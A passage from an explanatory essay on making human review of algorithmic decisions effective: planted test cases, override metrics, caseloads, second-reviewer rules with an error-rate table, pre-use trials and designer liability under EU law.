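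One railway rule that would be easy to copy requires companies to write down their assumptions about how people will perform, so that they can later compare them with experience. Under such a rule, a bank that expects its officers to catch 70 percent of wrongful refusals would have to record that figure and then check it. The Army assumed that Patriot's operators would make up for the software's classification errors, but according to Hawley, nobody had tested this.

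### Testing the reviewers

An organisation can test its reviewers by slipping cases with known errors into their ordinary work. Airports similarly test baggage screeners with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of bags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including such cases in reviewers' training. The evidence that this training helps is thin, and the knee study could not test it because it had no untrained group.

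Planted cases are more clearly useful for measurement, if there are enough of them. If a reviewer catches half of the planted errors, the margin of error on her catch rate is roughly 22 percentage points with 20 cases, 10 points with 100, and 5 points with 400. An employer would need months to judge one reviewer fairly, but it could assess a department of 40 reviewers by giving each of them ten cases, for a total of 400.

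The test must also include correct outputs. Otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score, even though under the error-rate model she could do more harm than good. People also look harder when they meet errors more often, so if an employer plants too many errors, its reviewers will seem more vigilant than they are in normal work.

Override rates are easier to collect, because the software can log each override, but they are also easier to misread. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that inspectors examine them together with the reasons for rejection, the time spent and the reviewers' training, and then read a selection of cases, since a high correction rate does not prove good oversight. Green goes further and objects to policies that expect regular overrides. He argues that if nobody trusts an algorithm without them, the agency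 should improve it or stop using it.

He still wants agencies to track overrides for racial disparities, which is probably their best use, since an overall rate can hide them.

Complaint numbers also mislead, because people may not know how to complain or may fear that complaining will count against them. *Just AI Governance* therefore suggests testing whether people can use the complaints procedure and checking that a different person reconsiders the case.

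### Time, screens and second opinions

Faas and colleagues draw on earlier research that sets four conditions for an effective overseer. She must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise when she should, be in control of herself (not exhausted, for example) and want to do the job properly. An excessive workload undermines at least two of these conditions, because it tires her and leaves her too little time to find out what is wrong with a file.

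A limit on daily caseload would be easy to enforce but expensive. At ten minutes per application, an officer can review 48 in an eight-hour day, so a bank that now gives one officer 300 a day would need more than six officers. It could instead review fewer cases, such as refusals close to the cut-off, but then nobody would check for mistakes in scores far from it. A fixed limit also doesn't account for some files taking longer to review than others.

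Giving reviewers more time won't help if they put themselves at risk by disagreeing with the system. Many American states require doctors or pharmacists to consult a monitoring system before prescribing or dispensing controlled drugs. The company behind one widely used risk score insists that the score should not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, so she has a strong reason to refuse the drug even if the score is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that overriding a system should not hurt a reviewer's career. Allegheny County does nearly the opposite by requiring staff to justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the system easier than overriding it.

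The best-supported change to the screen is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Green cites experiments in which this improved how people worked with an algorithm. The West Point cadets also answered first, which may partly explain why they followed so few wrong recommendations, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately. The method takes longer, and a reviewer in a hurry could enter a guess. Punzi and colleagues suggest that recruitment tools might reveal information in stages or offer several alternatives instead of a single prediction. More openness about how the algorithm works is less promising, since one study in Green's review found that it made people worse at detecting the model's errors.

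A second reviewer can help or harm, depending on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. In the table, a second reviewer is added to the error-rate model. The two work independently, and each catches half of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides 1 percent of its correct outputs.

| Who can override the machine | Final error rate if the machine is wrong 10% of the time | Final error rate if the machine is wrong 2% of the time |
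|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 5.9% | 1.98% |
| Either of two reviewers | 4.3% | 2.45% |
| Two reviewers, only if they agree | 7.5% | 1.5% |

With the poor machine, letting either reviewer override it works best. With the good machine, that rule gives worse results than no review at all, and requiring both reviewers to agree before overriding it works better. Real reviewers will tend to make the same mistakes, so the differences between the rules will be smaller. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches suits cases where a false match is the main danger, because either person can block a match.

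### Trials before use

Testing a particular system together with the people who use it would answer most of these questions. In his 2022 survey, Green found no policy that required such a test before an algorithm went into use. American medical device rules come close to requiring one for some products, but it is easier to test whether a nurse can operate a pump than whether a caseworker can recognise a bad prediction.

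*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for effective oversight, describes the most demanding standard, under which the person and the AI together must perform better than either alone. The knee-scan clinicians met it, while the least experienced mammography readers did worse than the AI suggestions they received. A hospital would have learned from a trial which of these situations it was in, but not how good was good enough, or what to do if the combination outperformed the doctors but not the AI. Baum and Laux warn that nobody has an objective measure of "safe enough" on which to base a threshold.

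People also behave differently when they know researchers are watching, and a caseworker who checks 40 files carefully in a laboratory may be less careful by her four-thousandth file at work. Planted cases after adoption would show how far her performance had slipped. Trials and planted cases therefore work best together, and a law that required both would let regulators compare the results.

### Liability for designers

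Courts could also hold designers liable for systems that make reviewers likely to fail. According to Crootof and colleagues, American judges regularly hold the human in the loop liable for accidents involving robots, rather than the robotic system or the people who designed and deployed it. After the collision of the USS John S. McCain, the Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. The captain's treatment is an example of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system's failure. Boeing, by contrast, agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion after American prosecutors charged it with fraud over the 737 Max. But that case depended on deception, which most confusing screens don't involve.

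Chiodo and colleagues want the law to assign responsibility without making a scapegoat of the person in the loop. They note that if this person can only stop the machine, its designer is fairly clearly responsible for what it produces, but if the work passes back and forth between person and machine, nobody may be able to say whose contribution caused the harm. The close collaboration they favour therefore makes liability harder to allocate. A court could avoid part of the problem by asking whether the design would foreseeably mislead a competent reviewer, regardless of what the actual reviewer was thinking.

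The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data. A patient could therefore sue the manufacturer of a medical AI if its misleading display led a doctor to injure her. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a wrongly refused loan, so Maria would have to rely on other law, such as her right to compensation under the GDPR.
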